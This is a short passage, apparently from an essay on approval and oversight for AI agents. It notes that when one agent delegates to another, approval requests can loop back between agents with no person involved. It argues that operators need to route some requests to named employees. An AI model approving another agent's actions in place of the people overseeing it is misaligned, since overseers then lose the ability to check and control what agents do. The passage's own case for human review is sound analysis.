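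Feng's definition of a user also includes AI agents, which has no parallel in a robotaxi ride. If one agent assigns a task to another, the second may send its request for approval back to the first, with no person involved. An agent operator would therefore need to decide in advance which requests must go to a person and which employee receives them.
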